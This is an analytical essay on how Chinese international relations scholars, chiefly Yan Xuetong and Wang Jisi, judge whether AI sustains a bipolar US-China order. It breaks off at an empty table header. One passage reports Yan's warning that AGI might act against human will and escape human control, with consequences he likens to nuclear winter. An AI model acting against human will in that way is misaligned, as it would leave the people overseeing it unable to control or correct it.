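# Chinese international relations scholars on AI, bipolarity and the Thucydides trap

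## Polarity, power transition and the Chinese scholars in the debate

Chinese scholars of international relations disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the rivalry between the United States and China. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University holds that digital technology sustains an order with two superpowers. Wang Jisi of Peking University doubts that the order is that simple, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI makes war between the two countries more likely in some ways and less likely in others.

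In late 2026 the strongest AI models available to the public come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Polarity and power transition

Polarity is the number of states whose power places them in a class above all others. The order was bipolar during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were the only two such states, and unipolar after the Soviet collapse in 1991 left the United States without a peer. A multipolar order has three or more poles, like Europe between the Napoleonic Wars and the Crimean War, when several similarly powerful states managed the continent's affairs together. Poles need not be equal. The American economy was larger than the Soviet one throughout the Cold War, but no third state was nearly as powerful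 as either.

Yan prefers to speak of the international configuration (格局), which covers more than the number of poles. In a 2018 interview with the Chinese newspaper Cankao Xiaoxi, he said he judges it by the relative strength of the major states and by their strategic relations, or who sides with whom.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether two poles are safer than one or many. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that two superpowers watch each other closely and adjust quickly, so neither gains a dangerous lead unnoticed. Dale Copeland, another American, replied that bipolarity becomes dangerous as soon as one of the two pulls ahead or declines.

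Power transition theory holds that war is most likely when a rising state draws level with the dominant one, which has shaped the rules to suit itself. A rising state that dislikes those rules has some hope of winning a war only once it nears parity, when the dominant state also has reason to fight before it is overtaken. Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 is the usual example. The United States overtook Britain in the same period without a war, and supporters of the theory say this was because the Americans were broadly content with the order Britain had built. Graham Allison popularized a related idea, the "Thucydides trap", which is the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one.

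A security dilemma can set two states against each other even if neither wants to change the status quo. For example, one state may build a missile shield because it fears attack. Its neighbour worries that the builder could now strike first and escape retaliation, so it adds missiles, which seems to confirm the builder's original fear.

Relative gains are what a state gains compared with its rival. Suppose a trade agreement makes one state 5 per cent richer and its rival 10 per cent richer. Both are better off, but if their economies started at 100 and 80, they now stand at 105 and 88, and the rival has grown from 80 per cent of the first state's size to about 84 per cent. A government will sign if it expects only to trade with its rival, but may well refuse if it thinks it may have to fight. Much of the argument over AI is about which of these expectations Washington and Beijing hold.

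### Realists, liberals and moral realism

In international relations, "realist" and "liberal" refer to theories and have little to do with temperament or party. Realists start from the fact that no authority stands above states and conclude that each state must rely on its own power. Liberals accept that there is no such authority but think that trade, common institutions and domestic politics can make cooperation worthwhile.

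Feng, He and Li (2019) reviewed five leading Chinese journals in *How China Sees the World* and found that realist Chinese scholars tended to be pessimistic about relations with Washington, while liberal ones stressed economic interdependence and shared concerns. The American China specialist David Shambaugh also found a growing interest among Chinese scholars in "liberal" subjects, alongside a persistent attachment to "realist" ones such as relations among the major powers.

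Still, Chinese scholars fit Western theoretical categories only loosely. Some of the best-known Chinese theorists draw on Confucian and Daoist thought as well as on Western theory. Ren Xiao and a group of colleagues in Shanghai, for instance, argue that states of different kinds can live in symbiosis, each finding strength in the others' differences. Their view resembles liberal interdependence, but they reject the liberal belief that democracies are more reliable partners. Von Sydow (2026), in *China rises in an unstable world*, read about 60 Chinese articles, reports and commentaries for their forecasts, and noted that talk of a balance of power is common but seldom leads to a consistently realist explanation. A strict realist would attribute the conflict to the balance itself, whichever states were involved, but the Chinese texts more often attribute it to American conduct.

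Yan's own theory, moral realism, uses political leadership to explain how a rising state can displace a dominant one that is still ahead in wealth, technology and arms. A state's strength determines its interests, and its type of leadership determines its strategy for pursuing them. At home the leadership may be inactive, conservative, proactive or aggressive. Abroad it may take the form of tyranny, hegemony or "humane authority", Yan's rendering of the classical Chinese term *wangdao*, literally "the kingly way". In the interview with Cankao Xiaoxi, Yan said that force produces leadership that nobody welcomes, inducements produce leadership that others accept without admiring, and example produces leadership that they willingly support. Yan even wants strong states that break the rules to be punished more heavily than weak ones. Morality in this theory adds to power rather than replacing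 it, because a state that keeps its own rules attracts followers, who make it stronger.

In *Ideal Morality and Realist Interest of Moral Realism* (2024), Yan and Fang treat leadership as the theory's "core independent variable", the main factor used to explain outcomes. Two Russian researchers, Krivokhizh and Soboleva, report the complaint that the theory lacks clear definitions. This seems a serious problem, because unless observers can recognise better leadership before the dominant state has fallen behind, they can use the theory only to identify the winner afterwards.

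### The scholars

Yan, who headed Tsinghua's Institute of International Relations for many years, is the most committed theorist of the group and the most willing to attach dates to predictions. Wang Jisi, a specialist on the United States, is more doubtful about neat theories. In December 2025 Wang saw "more hawks on both sides", according to the South China Morning Post's *Beyond bipolar* (2025), and wondered whether knowing the United States better makes Chinese people like it more. Wang still wanted more dialogue, and had argued in the title of a January 2025 article that only giving up zero-sum thinking offers a better future.

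Cai Cuihong, at Fudan University in Shanghai, studies the politics of digital technology. Cai calls the US-China relationship "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争), meaning competition limited by the supply chains, risks and technical communities that both sides share. Zhao Minghao, also at Fudan, writes on American strategy toward China. Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao are both at Tsinghua. Xiao works mainly on the international governance of AI, and Sun on American and European foreign policy. Both care more about keeping the competition within rules than about how many poles the international system has.

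Di Dongsheng, a political economist at Renmin University in Beijing, is the most combative. In the September 2025 essay *China's AI Strategy*, Di ranked the United States slightly ahead of China in AI, and both far ahead of everyone else. Di thought American companies were chasing a superintelligence that might never arrive, while Chinese companies sold working tools to paying customers. Di urged Beijing to spread cheap Chinese AI through the developing world in a "land-grabbing" spirit, at a loss if necessary. The essay predates the advances of 2026, and its picture of American AI as mostly speculation now looks badly outdated.

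### Writing close to the state

All seven work at state universities, and some are in regular contact with officials. Di has frequent exchanges with the foreign ministry, the industry ministry and the state planning commission. Jian (2023) observes in *The Constructive Role of Scholarship in the China-US Relationship* that working between academia and policy complicates scholars' objectivity and independence, most of all in work on relations with the United States.

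One effect is that scholars mix analysis with advice. Zhou's *中美战略竞争与国际政治研究转向的强化*, a review of Chinese scholarship from 2020, starts as a survey of the literature, quotes Xi Jinping, and ends with recommendations to Beijing and Washington. Wang and Jiang (2026), both of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, say at the outset that they will apply Marxist theory in its current Chinese form and hope to help policy planners. Scholars can also influence officials. Beijing's foreign policy slogans are vague, as Mokry (2018) points out in *Decoding Chinese Concepts for the Global Order*, and scholars help to give them meaning.

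Censorship applies to everything published in China but leaves room for real disagreement. In Zhou's review, Xie Tao argues that China can no longer keep a low profile and must meet competition with competition, while Chen Xiangyang considers the low profile still essential. Von Sydow found analysts who expect Russia to turn back toward the West, which is awkward for a government that treats Moscow as its chief partner. Other subjects are missing. The same texts cover the risk of war over Taiwan at length, but not whether the island will become part of China.

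Chinese scholars who criticise policy tend to invoke official authority. Jia Qingguo, a professor at Peking University, complained about the rules for meeting foreigners in a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. South China Morning Post's *China's restrictions on overseas academic exchanges 'could harm policy'* reports that some institutes required two people's approval for a meeting and a detailed report afterwards, and barred scholars from seeing the same foreigner more than twice a year. Jia accepted that some limits were necessary but warned that excessive ones deprived the government of good advice. Jia (2021), in *Have good academic exchanges and tell good Chinese stories*, opens the case for openness with Xi's remark that openness brings progress, using the quotation to support his complaint as well as to show deference.

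The discipline has also become more insular. In an article published in translation by The East is Read as *Yan Xuetong warns of insulation of International Relations discipline in China* (2024), Yan lists fewer foreign teachers and students, few academic conferences in China, a sharp fall in translations of foreign work, and universities that have mostly stopped encouraging staff to submit to journals abroad. Chinese sources have also grown reluctant to talk one-on-one with foreigners, some for fear of government scrutiny, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Clouded Vision*.

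That leaves most foreign readers dependent on a few translators, chiefly newsletters such as Sinification and The East is Read. Their translators work carefully, often printing the Chinese beside a difficult phrase, but they choose what to translate and how to present it. Sinification ran Di's soberly titled essay, "Sino–US strategic competition in the age of artificial intelligence", under the headline "Encircling the cities from the countryside", a slogan of Mao's that Di uses once as a comparison. Yan's article was a plea that "opening up" is essential to the discipline, but its English headline presented it as a warning. Neither headline is false, but both make the author sound more dramatic than the original title does, so people who follow China through such newsletters will see more dramatic framing than readers of the journals.

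### What the texts can show

Surveys of Chinese scholars provide a partial check on these views. Feng and He questioned Chinese specialists on the United States in Beijing in 2012, and almost half expected America to remain the global hegemon for the next ten years. In a larger study, Feng and colleagues collected over 1,200 questionnaires at an annual conference of Chinese political scientists between 2014 and 2017. Respondents were confident of China's rise but did not expect it to displace the United States in the foreseeable future. Most called the relationship between the two countries neither good nor bad, and the rest leaned toward optimism. After the trade war began in 2018, Feng and colleagues concluded that the scholars had been too hopeful.

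Later polls are smaller. A survey report by Wang Jisi (2020) found that 32 per cent of Beijing experts viewed the United States favourably, against 21 per cent of the Chinese public. Only 5 per cent of the experts viewed Donald Trump favourably, against 17 per cent of the public, so scholars' views evidently cannot stand in for public opinion. In a telephone poll of 100 scholars, reported in Global Times' *China can deal with the US*, 62 per cent thought that Washington was waging a new cold war and 35 per cent disagreed. More than 90 per cent also thought that China could cope, but one would expect respondents to say so to a Chinese institute whose results were going to a state newspaper, which makes the 35 per cent who rejected the idea of a new cold war the more informative figure.

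The largest of these surveys ended five years before ChatGPT appeared, so the evidence for the period in which AI became central to the rivalry is mainly what scholars publish. Researchers differ on how much scholars' views reveal about those of China's leaders. Feng and colleagues place scholars in a "sub-elite" between the leadership and the public, and expressly do not claim that scholars' views represent the government's. Von Sydow hopes for tentative answers about what leaders believe, and therefore discarded texts that followed the official line too closely and gave extra attention to forecasts that Beijing would dislike. This is a sensible way to find sincere scholars, but it does much less to show that anyone in power agrees with them, and von Sydow concedes that inferring leaders' beliefs this way is speculative. A study in the China Leadership Monitor provides some evidence against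 the inference, finding that changes in Chinese writing about American decline do not closely track changes in Chinese foreign policy.

Chinese texts usually call the coming order multipolar, the official term, but they focus so heavily on the United States and China that von Sydow suspects many of the writers actually think of it as bipolar. Saying so would cast China as a challenger and the relationship as hostile, which would not suit Beijing's stated wish for cooperation. A scholar who denies that the world is bipolar may therefore believe it or may be following convention, and readers can judge which only from the argument offered. Yan has used the word "bipolar" openly for years, so he is harder to suspect of conformity on this point, though he could still be wrong.

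## Yan Xuetong's case that digital technology sustains a two-power order

Yan forecast a bipolar world for years before he connected it with digital technology. In 2012 he based the forecast on economic growth and defence spending. In 2020 he argued that the digital economy and cyberspace would keep the United States and China well ahead of other countries, and he made AI central to his argument only some years later. This sequence is relevant to judging how much of the two-power order the technology explains.

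### Strength and alignment

Of the two components of Yan's configuration, strength and alignment, he defines strength broadly. In *A Bipolar World is More Likely Than a Unipolar or Multipolar One* (2015) he put it as a formula:

*comprehensive national strength = political might × (military might + economic might + cultural might)*

In Yan's formula, which summarizes his moral realism, political might multiplies the other three elements, so a state with effective leadership can grow stronger while its economy slows. Yan used this to explain his claim that China's strength had risen faster since 2012 even though its growth rate had fallen. But he attached no numbers to political might, so nobody can calculate the result.

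Yan's forecast in *The Weakening of the Unipolar Configuration* (2012) shows why he counts alignments as well as capabilities. He expected the United States and China to move further ahead of all other countries in GDP, and to be the only countries able to spend more than $100 billion a year on defence. By capabilities alone, the world was becoming bipolar. But the United States had just improved its relations with France, Germany, India and Japan, while China, which avoids alliances on principle, had too few partners to compete. Yan concluded that the world would stay unipolar unless China formed a formal alliance with Russia. On this view, a state that approaches the leader in wealth is still not a pole if the other major states side with the leader.

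China has kept to non-alignment, and by 2018 Yan had stopped calling for an alliance. He told Cankao Xiaoxi that the two-power configuration could settle within five years. He said that the third-ranked state was no longer of the same order of magnitude as the top two, and that other major powers were clearly choosing between Washington and Beijing on specific issues.

That test is much easier to pass. A country that hosts American troops and backs China in a trade dispute would count as evidence for two poles both times. Yan may well have been right that rigid blocs were out of date, but he did not tell the newspaper why he had changed his standard, and by the one he used in 2012 the world would still be unipolar.

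### The argument, premise by premise

The fullest statement is by Yan (2020), in *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age*, an article for The Chinese Journal of International Politics, of which he is chief editor. A Chinese version followed in 2021. Yan dated the start of the bipolar rivalry to 2019 and expected the configuration to last at least two decades. With some help from his later essays and interviews, the argument comes down to four premises:

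1. Digital technology is becoming the main source of national wealth and a core part of national security.
2. Only the United States and China have the capacity to lead in it.
3. War does not help either of them to lead, so they compete mainly through innovation, which upsets the distribution of power more slowly than war does.
4. Other states cannot meet their own needs, so they choose between American and Chinese technology and standards, issue by issue.

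If all four hold, the two powers stay far ahead and other states continue to organize their relations around those two, so both components of the configuration are stable.

Yan bases his claim about wealth on the economics of data, which he explained to Chinese businesspeople in *Trajectory of China-U.S. Relations in New International Order* (2023). A company collects records of purchases, taxi rides and meals, processes and analyses them on fast machines, and sells a service based on the analysis. Each use of the service generates more data, whereas burning coal depletes it, so Yan sees no natural limit to digital wealth.

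He also told them that the digital economy was growing 1.5 times as fast as the economy as a whole. If it made up 40 per cent of an economy growing at 4 per cent a year, it would grow at 6 per cent a year and reach about 48 per cent of the economy after ten years.

In *Avoiding War, but Always Worried* (2021), Yan wrote that the digital economy, "broadly defined", made up more than half of American GDP and nearly 40 per cent of Chinese GDP. Broad definitions include the part of farming, manufacturing and retail that runs on digital tools, so they give far larger shares than narrow ones, which count only the digital industries. The broad figures measure how much a country depends on digital technology but not whether it can produce any, since a country could run its whole economy on imported chips and software.

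On security, Yan argued in a talk at Harvard that cyber protection now defines national security more than troops, bases and navies do, according to the Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Bipolar Rivalry in the Digital Age* (2020). He later used the war in Ukraine as an example, writing in a 2023 journal article, translated as *Yan Xuetong on the era of regression in international politics*, that Russia's military advantage on the ground failed to achieve its political aims because Russia was weaker than NATO in cyberspace. Yan notes in the same article that the United States, Germany, Britain, France and Japan sent Ukraine military aid, which could explain much of Russia's failure without cyberspace, so the example is not a strong one.

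Yan offers less support than one would expect for the claim that only two states can lead. He wrote in the abstract of a 2020 lecture, *Implications of China-US Competition in the Digital Age*, that digital superiority depends on producing more scientists and engineers than the other side. In the 2023 speech, he said that Russia has a national plan for a digital economy but lacks the foundation to carry it out and can only sell natural resources.

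The United States and China cannot owe their lead over other countries to data, since India has about as many people as China to generate it. Yan calls chip performance the heart of digital technology, but he also notes that American subsidies were meant to get Samsung and TSMC, as well as Intel, to build factories in the United States. Samsung is South Korean and TSMC is Taiwanese, so companies outside both powers make some of the hardware on which leadership depends.

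The fourth premise, about choosing sides, predates the digital argument. Yan predicted a "two-track" foreign policy for most states in *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, published in Foreign Affairs at the start of 2019. Western allies stayed close to Washington on security within NATO while trading heavily with China, and several had joined Beijing in trying to reform the World Trade Organization. In the 2020 lecture, Yan tied this pattern to digital technology, arguing that most countries would hedge and that their policy on communication technology would play a crucial role in their relations with each power. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, was the obvious case at the time.

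His more recent examples suggest that security concerns mostly shape a country's choice of technology, rather than the reverse. In *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, Yan (2026) expects Brazil to adopt Chinese technical standards because it sees the United States as its greatest threat in cyberspace, and Japan to adopt American ones because it relies on American military protection. In both cases the security concern comes before the choice of technology, though shared standards may later deepen the alignment, as Yan expects them to do for Japan's digital trade with the United States.

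South Korea is a difficult case for the idea that states choose sides issue by issue. In 2013, Yan predicted that East Asian countries would continue to rely on China for trade and on the United States for security. He admitted that this was wrong in a December 2023 interview from the Shanghai news site The Paper, translated by csloh in *the world in 2024*. Washington had redefined economic security as part of national security, and others followed. South Korea joined the American-led "Chip 4" partnership on semiconductors and, by Yan's account, then criticised China's cooperation with Russia and North Korea and spoke up on Taiwan. Its economic and security choices had become linked, and this happened in semiconductors, where his theory suggests the most important choices would be made.

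### Where the twenty years come from

In the same interview Yan said that how long a configuration lasts depends on how great powers compete. If their leaders prefer war, it changes within a few years, as it did after the two world wars. If they prefer to spread their ideology, proxy wars multiply and it may last ten years or more. If they compete through technological innovation, it may last twenty years or more.

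For Yan, the decisive factor is how leaders prefer to compete, as one would expect from his moral realism. Digital technology matters because it gives them a reason to prefer innovation. His twenty-year estimate therefore depends on leaders' choices, and would shrink to a few years if they ignored the economics of data and fought anyway.

Yan had also been more careful in 2018, when he told Cankao Xiaoxi that judging the international situation more than ten years ahead has no scientific basis. His new book keeps to that limit, but his forecasts within it have a mixed record. In 2012, when China had half of America's GDP, he expected it to draw level within a decade if it grew at 8.5 per cent a year and the United States at less than 3.8 per cent. At rates close to those it would take more than fifteen years, and by his own later figures China had reached nearly 70 per cent of American GDP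 by 2022. Yan judged 82.3 per cent of his predictions for 2023 to be accurate, though people tend to grade their own forecasts leniently.

### How the rivalry differs from the Cold War

In 2015 Yan named three conditions that made the US-Soviet contest a cold war: mutual nuclear deterrence, ideological conflict, and proxy war as the main way of competing. Deterrence still holds between the United States and China, but he thought they disagreed over international norms rather than ideology, and would compete by innovating and winning friends. By 2021 he was defining a cold war as "a type of war" that great powers fight through proxies to spread an ideology.

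By that definition, a contest over technology cannot be a cold war, however bitter it becomes, so part of the dispute is about what "cold war" means. The autumn 2020 issue of The Chinese Journal of International Politics, which published Yan's article, also included "Preventing the China-U.S. Cold War from Turning Hot" by the American realist Christopher Layne.

Yan's claim that technology has replaced ideology as the driver is weaker than it looks, because the two reasons he gave in 2021 for why neither side would try to spread its system have little to do with digital technology. He argued that China's ideology hinders its own expansion abroad, and that populism in the United States prevents Washington from promoting liberalism.

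In the 2018 interview, Yan treated ideological conflict as a current danger. He said that material interests leave room for compromise, but that in an ideological dispute, if one side is right then the other is wrong, which people find very hard to accept. He also said that political forces would probably regroup along lines other than ideology, but the China Media Project's translation has them regrouping "along ideological lines", which may have given English readers the opposite impression of his forecast.

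In 2026 Yan listed the periods of severe ideological conflict between the two countries since 1949, the latest from 2015 to 2024. By his dating, such conflict overlapped with digital competition for years, including 2019 and 2020, when he was writing that ideology no longer drove the competition. Both claims can be true if ideology was prominent but not decisive, and Yan does say that leaders can choose whether to make an issue of it.

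The digital argument's clearest addition is its prediction that proxy wars will be rare. In early 2019 Yan wrote that such wars could not be ruled out, but in the 2020 article he expected few of them. He told the magazine Caixin in May 2020 that the fiercer the technological competition became, the less likely they would be, as the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy reports. In 2021 he explained that states once fought for land and its resources, but digital innovation now lets them create wealth from data faster than they could gain it by conquest. He also argued that war does not make a country's networks safer.

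This covers wars for profit and wars to spread a creed. States also fight over territory they consider their own, and in 2018 Yan named Taiwanese separatism as possibly the greatest external risk to China over the following ten years. Russia invaded Ukraine two months after the 2021 essay appeared, which shows that not every large state considers land wars pointless in the digital age. The invasion does not refute Yan, because his claim concerned the United States and China.

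He has also drawn inconsistent conclusions from the invasion. In the April 2023 speech, he counted at least 200,000 military deaths in a single year and said that casualties were rising again. In the article from the same year, he wrote that war deaths are declining in the digital age, partly because precise weapons kill fewer people than cruder ones.

Yan expects an "uneasy peace" rather than proxy wars, with governments attacking each other's networks, breaking agreements, dealing in bad faith and cutting technological ties. Cyberattacks can do great economic damage without killing many people. Yan thinks they are harder to manage than the danger of a proxy war, and points out that one video summit between the American and Chinese presidents in November 2021 calmed tensions over Taiwan.

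Digital technology also makes governments feel less safe at home. The digital economy widens inequality, cyberattacks deepen political divisions, and social media can quickly turn the public against a government. Leaders then make foreign policy with their own political survival in mind, which makes them harder for other countries to predict.

However, the broken agreements can be explained without digital technology. In 2018, Yan predicted that states would ignore rules and promises because power was shifting, the old norms had weakened and nobody could establish new ones. His examples in *The Age of Uneasy Peace* were the treaties and bodies that the first Trump administration had left that year, including the Iran nuclear deal, and he blamed nationalism for the withdrawals.

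### Two mentalities at once

In the 2020 article, Yan argues that policymakers in the early digital age act on two mentalities at once. Judging from his talks of that year, policymakers with a Cold War mentality sort countries by ideology and geography and measure security in troops and bases. With a digital mentality, they measure security by how well a country protects its networks, and judge other countries by the technology they use. At Harvard he predicted that labels such as "the West" and "the South" would give way to ones such as "digitalized" and "under-connected".

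The mixture is clearest in the groups that Yan listed in 2023, such as the American Clean Network programme, which aimed to keep Chinese suppliers out of telecoms networks, and a semiconductor alliance of the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These groups seek a technological lead, which is a digital concern, but they do so by gathering political friends and shutting out an adversary, as in the Cold War. "Friend-shoring", or moving supply chains to politically reliable countries, combines the two in the same way.

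This also helps explain why the peace is uneasy. Leaders who think digitally see little to gain from fighting, but the Cold War habit of suspicion makes them unwilling to depend on the other side, so they break off ties without going to war. However, almost any policy fits this idea. One can attribute chip subsidies to the digital mentality and the recruitment of allies to the Cold War mentality. Yan would need to say beforehand which mentality will prevail in which circumstances.

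### From telecoms to AGI

Yan brought AI into this argument late. He did not mention it in the 2018 interview or in *The Age of Uneasy Peace*, though he remarked in the latter that technological innovation was becoming the main source of wealth. In his talks and interviews of 2020, his main example was telecommunications.

Yan mentioned AI in two places in the 2023 speech. He quoted two warnings that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, gave the General Assembly in 2019 and 2021 of a world splitting in two, with separate approaches to AI among the divisions. He also used ChatGPT to illustrate the collection of data, saying that it is not omniscient but gathers information from the internet, analyses grammar and predicts the most likely wording. At the time, Yan saw AI as a good way of handling data, and he thought data was what mattered.

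Yan also cited Guterres and President Macron of France as evidence that world leaders had begun to admit that the order was bipolar. This is not quite consistent, because Yan dismisses leaders who talk of multipolarity as merely polite, like people giving compliments. His argument has some merit in Macron's case, because a French president who says that Europe must choose between two poles is conceding that France is not one, and people seldom make unwelcome admissions out of courtesy. Guterres's remarks are weaker evidence, because in 2021 he said that he feared where the world was heading, not that it was already there. Yan's assumption that a secretary-general must speak for most member states is also doubtful.

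By January 2026 AI had become central to Yan's argument. In the summary of his new book, *Inflection of History*, he describes AI as moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and treats cyberspace and AI as the main arena of the rivalry between the United States and China. He expects both armies to reorganise around intelligent weapons. He warns that AGI might act against human will, with consequences perhaps as severe as nuclear winter, and predicts that the two countries will make joint rules for it. StratNews Global's *G-2 Not Feasible, G-0 Era Coming, Says Chinese Expert* (2026) reports that he nonetheless dismisses the idea of a governing "G-2".

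The structure of the argument has hardly changed since 2020, but AI has replaced telecoms equipment as the technology that only two states can master and that everyone else must get from one of them. The main new element is the risk that AI might escape human control, which nobody feared from telephone networks. This risk gives the two powers a common interest that the original argument lacked.

### Cause or reinforcement

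Yan's own record is the best evidence that digital technology did not create the two-power order. He predicted bipolarity in 2012, 2015 and 2018 without the digital argument, and in 2019 he still wrote that the "fundamental driver" of the move to bipolarity was "raw economic and military clout". In support, he projected that by 2023 the United States might spend $800 billion on defence and China more than $300 billion, with no other power spending more than $80 billion.

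Even in his 2023 speech, where he emphasises digital technology most, Yan bases the bipolar order on shares of world GDP. Between 1990 and 2022 the American share slipped from 26 to 25 per cent, China's rose from 1 to 18, and Britain's fell from 5 to 3. China achieved much of that rise by exporting manufactured goods, as Yan stressed in 2019. Jennifer Lind, an American specialist on East Asia interviewed by the Oxford journal STAIR, also argues that the system is bipolar, and she credits "China's Rise" in the title of her article on the subject. AI became a major industry only towards the end of this period, so it can hardly be the cause of the bipolar order if general growth in wealth and arms is enough to explain how that order began.

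Europe would have been a good test of whether digital capability separates the poles from other powers. The European Union's economy is similar in size to those of the United States and China, so a lack of chips and leading digital companies could explain why it isn't a pole. But when Yan discussed Europe in 2023, he said that its economy was just as large during the Cold War and nobody called it a pole then. He argued similarly about Japan, whose GDP was larger than the Soviet Union's in the 1980s, but the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and a far stronger army, and was well ahead in film, painting and sport. These answers are reasonable, but they rely on older kinds of power rather than digital capability.

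That leaves the more modest claim that digital technology preserves an existing gap. Yan seems mainly to mean this, since he writes in the 2020 article that the configuration will "remain in place". His mechanism is plausible. If data grows with use and innovation turns it into wealth, countries that start ahead should stay ahead. To show that this happens, he would have to compare how fast third countries catch up in digital industries with how fast they catch up in other industries. He has not done so, and in 2026 he says only that the digital capabilities of the two powers "may far exceed" everyone else's.

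The American and Chinese lead in AI fits Yan's claim well. Open-weight models fit it less well, because a third country that runs one on its own machines needs less from either power than it did when choosing who would build its telephone network.

Rapid progress in AI could also make the twenty-year estimate wrong. Yan told the businesspeople in 2023 that whoever gains the upper hand in cyberspace can win the whole competition. If he is right, the two-power order lasts only until one power gains that lead. A lead in telecoms equipment or payment apps was seldom large enough to matter so much, but a lead in AGI might be, because the first country to have it could use it to improve its AI faster than its rival could. The technology that keeps other countries from becoming superpowers would then leave one superpower instead of two, possibly well within the twenty years. Yan avoids this outcome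 in his 2026 forecast by expecting China to keep closing the gap with the United States, but his argument about digital technology doesn't show that it will.

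## Whether the world is bipolar: Chinese objections and the test of AI capability

Wang Jisi agrees with Yan that the United States and China are the two most powerful states, but denies that this makes the world bipolar. In an online talk with the University of Hong Kong in December 2025, Wang described the order as "two superpowers and many strong powers", the South China Morning Post reported. The Cold War had two rival alliance blocs, and Wang sees nothing like them today. American alliances still exist but are weaker, while China is non-aligned and has few allies. Most other countries are "multi-aligned". European governments, for example, remain allies of Washington but also want closer relations with China and India. Wang thinks the divide between developed and developing countries matters more than any other.

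Yan has used almost the same words to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2018 he told Cankao Xiaoxi that the world was moving from one superpower to two (两超), which he equated with becoming bipolar. In his 2023 speech he asked why people did not replace "one superpower and many great powers", a common Chinese description of the post-Cold War world, with two superpowers and many great powers. If polarity is just the number of states in a class above all others, Wang has described a bipolar world, though he declines to call it that. But Yan's idea of a configuration also includes alignment, and Wang's objection is a good one on that point. Yan himself made much the same argument in 2012, when he said that China had too few partners for the world to be bipolar.

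The two also differ over how other governments behave. Wang thinks most of them can keep up ties with both powers. Yan said in 2023 that the rivalry was pushing more and more countries to take sides, and that growing complaints from Southeast Asia showed how visible the two-power structure had become. But in his 2026 forecast, Yan expects France and Germany to hedge between the two powers in 2035, and America's military partners to cooperate with it more loosely than in 2024. Here he concedes a good deal to Wang. Wang would call a country that buys American weapons and sells its goods to China "multi-aligned", while Yan would say it is "choosing sides on specific issues". It is hard to see what evidence would show which description is right.

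A better test is whether a country can still use both powers' products within a single field. In AI, governments and companies could combine American and Chinese components a few years ago, but Washington and Beijing are now closing off that option, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026). So Yan may be right about AI even if Wang is right about diplomacy in general.

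American specialists are similarly divided. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, Thomas Fingar of Stanford argued that looking at the world mainly through US-China competition overlooks the choices of third countries. Clifford Kupchan of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, thought the US-China relationship increasingly resembled the US-Soviet one (PR Newswire, 2026).

### A bipolar phase on the way to multipolarity

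Some Chinese scholars treat bipolarity as a temporary stage. An Gang, a fellow of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wrote the opening essay of the center's annual report, *Inflection Point 2025* (An, Da and colleagues, 2025). An says that "many believe" the world will pass through a transitional phase with "bipolar" characteristics before it becomes fully multipolar. An does not name any of these people, so the essay is weak evidence of how common the view is.

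The essay also leaves unclear what would end the transition. An expects other major countries to rise, but says that a China-US "dual core" leads the current industrial revolution. An compares the race for AGI to a 100-metre sprint whose winners will supply the world's products, services and even values. If AGI arrives within five to ten years, as An says people expect, such a race would prolong the bipolar phase or leave a single winner. The essay does not explain how either outcome would lead to multipolarity.

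An also claims that 2025 ended the long period of "a strong US and a weak China" and began one of broadly balanced competition. Two other Tsinghua scholars, Yan and Sun (2026), were more cautious. In *The Desired Global Order from Beijing's Perspective*, they wrote that China's material capabilities are still substantially below those of the United States, and that Beijing therefore does not intend to replace Washington as global leader in the foreseeable future. Yan can accept this gap and still call the world bipolar, because poles need not be equal, provided that China's lead over the next-strongest state is larger than the US lead over China.

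### Why Beijing avoids the word "bipolar"

The Chinese government wants an "equal and orderly multipolar world". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Multipolarity is what the international landscape should look like* (2026) summarizes how foreign minister Wang Yi explained both adjectives at a press conference in March 2026. "Equal" means that every nation, whatever its size or strength, is an equal member of the international community. "Orderly" means that all countries uphold the UN Charter and the basic norms of international relations.

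These are mostly statements about how states should treat each other, and they could hold under almost any distribution of power. If every nation were literally a pole, the world would have no poles in the scholars' sense. Wang Yi acknowledged that China and the United States have a significant impact on the world, but added that it contains more than 190 countries. Official multipolarity is therefore largely an aim, while Yan's bipolarity is a description, so a person could accept both.

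The word "bipolar" is awkward in Beijing partly because it sounds like a claim to run the world jointly with Washington. Donald Trump described his October 2025 meeting with Xi Jinping as a "G2". Wang Jisi said that some Chinese might welcome the implied recognition of China as number two, but that the idea could marginalise the Global South and no other country would agree with it. Gu Bin, a law scholar in Beijing, argued in *Why China Must Reject Trump's G2 (Group of Two) Narrative* (2026) that other countries are already adapting to multilateralism without the United States, so China should not accept a narrative centred on two countries.

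China also wants to win followers. Yan and Sun describe a government that has a strong ambition to lead global governance and believes its model of modernisation appeals to most developing countries. Calling the world bipolar would imply that those countries belong to a lower class of state, which would be tactless while China is courting them. Beijing also campaigns against military alliances, and many people associate "bipolar" with NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

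None of this shows that the world has more than two poles. The United States and the Soviet Union were poles for four decades without governing the world together, and Yan rejects the G2 but insists that the world is bipolar.

Yan told Chinese businesspeople in 2023, without mentioning Wang Jisi, that every government has a reason to call the world multipolar, whether or not it is. In his account, Americans who say "bipolar" admit that China is their equal. Russians, Indians, Japanese, Brazilians and Europeans who say it admit that their own countries are not China's equals, and Chinese who say it offend everyone else. He added that politicians had been announcing multipolarity for thirty years without the world becoming multipolar. He thought governments would eventually have to decide which of the two structures to base their policies on, whatever they said in public.

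This explains well why politicians' statements are poor evidence. It works less well against Wang Jisi, who accepts that there are two superpowers and whose objection concerns alliances, not other countries' feelings. It also does not show that the world is bipolar, since a polite statement can still be true. To show that, Yan needs evidence about capabilities.

### Three measures of AI capability

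AI is a useful test because Yan now treats it as one of the main arenas of the rivalry. One can compare the gap between the United States and China with the gap between China and the third-ranked country. The second gap is the large one in a bipolar order, while the first is the large one in a unipolar order. If China is close to several other countries, the phrase "many strong powers" matters most in Wang's formula.

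| Measure | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
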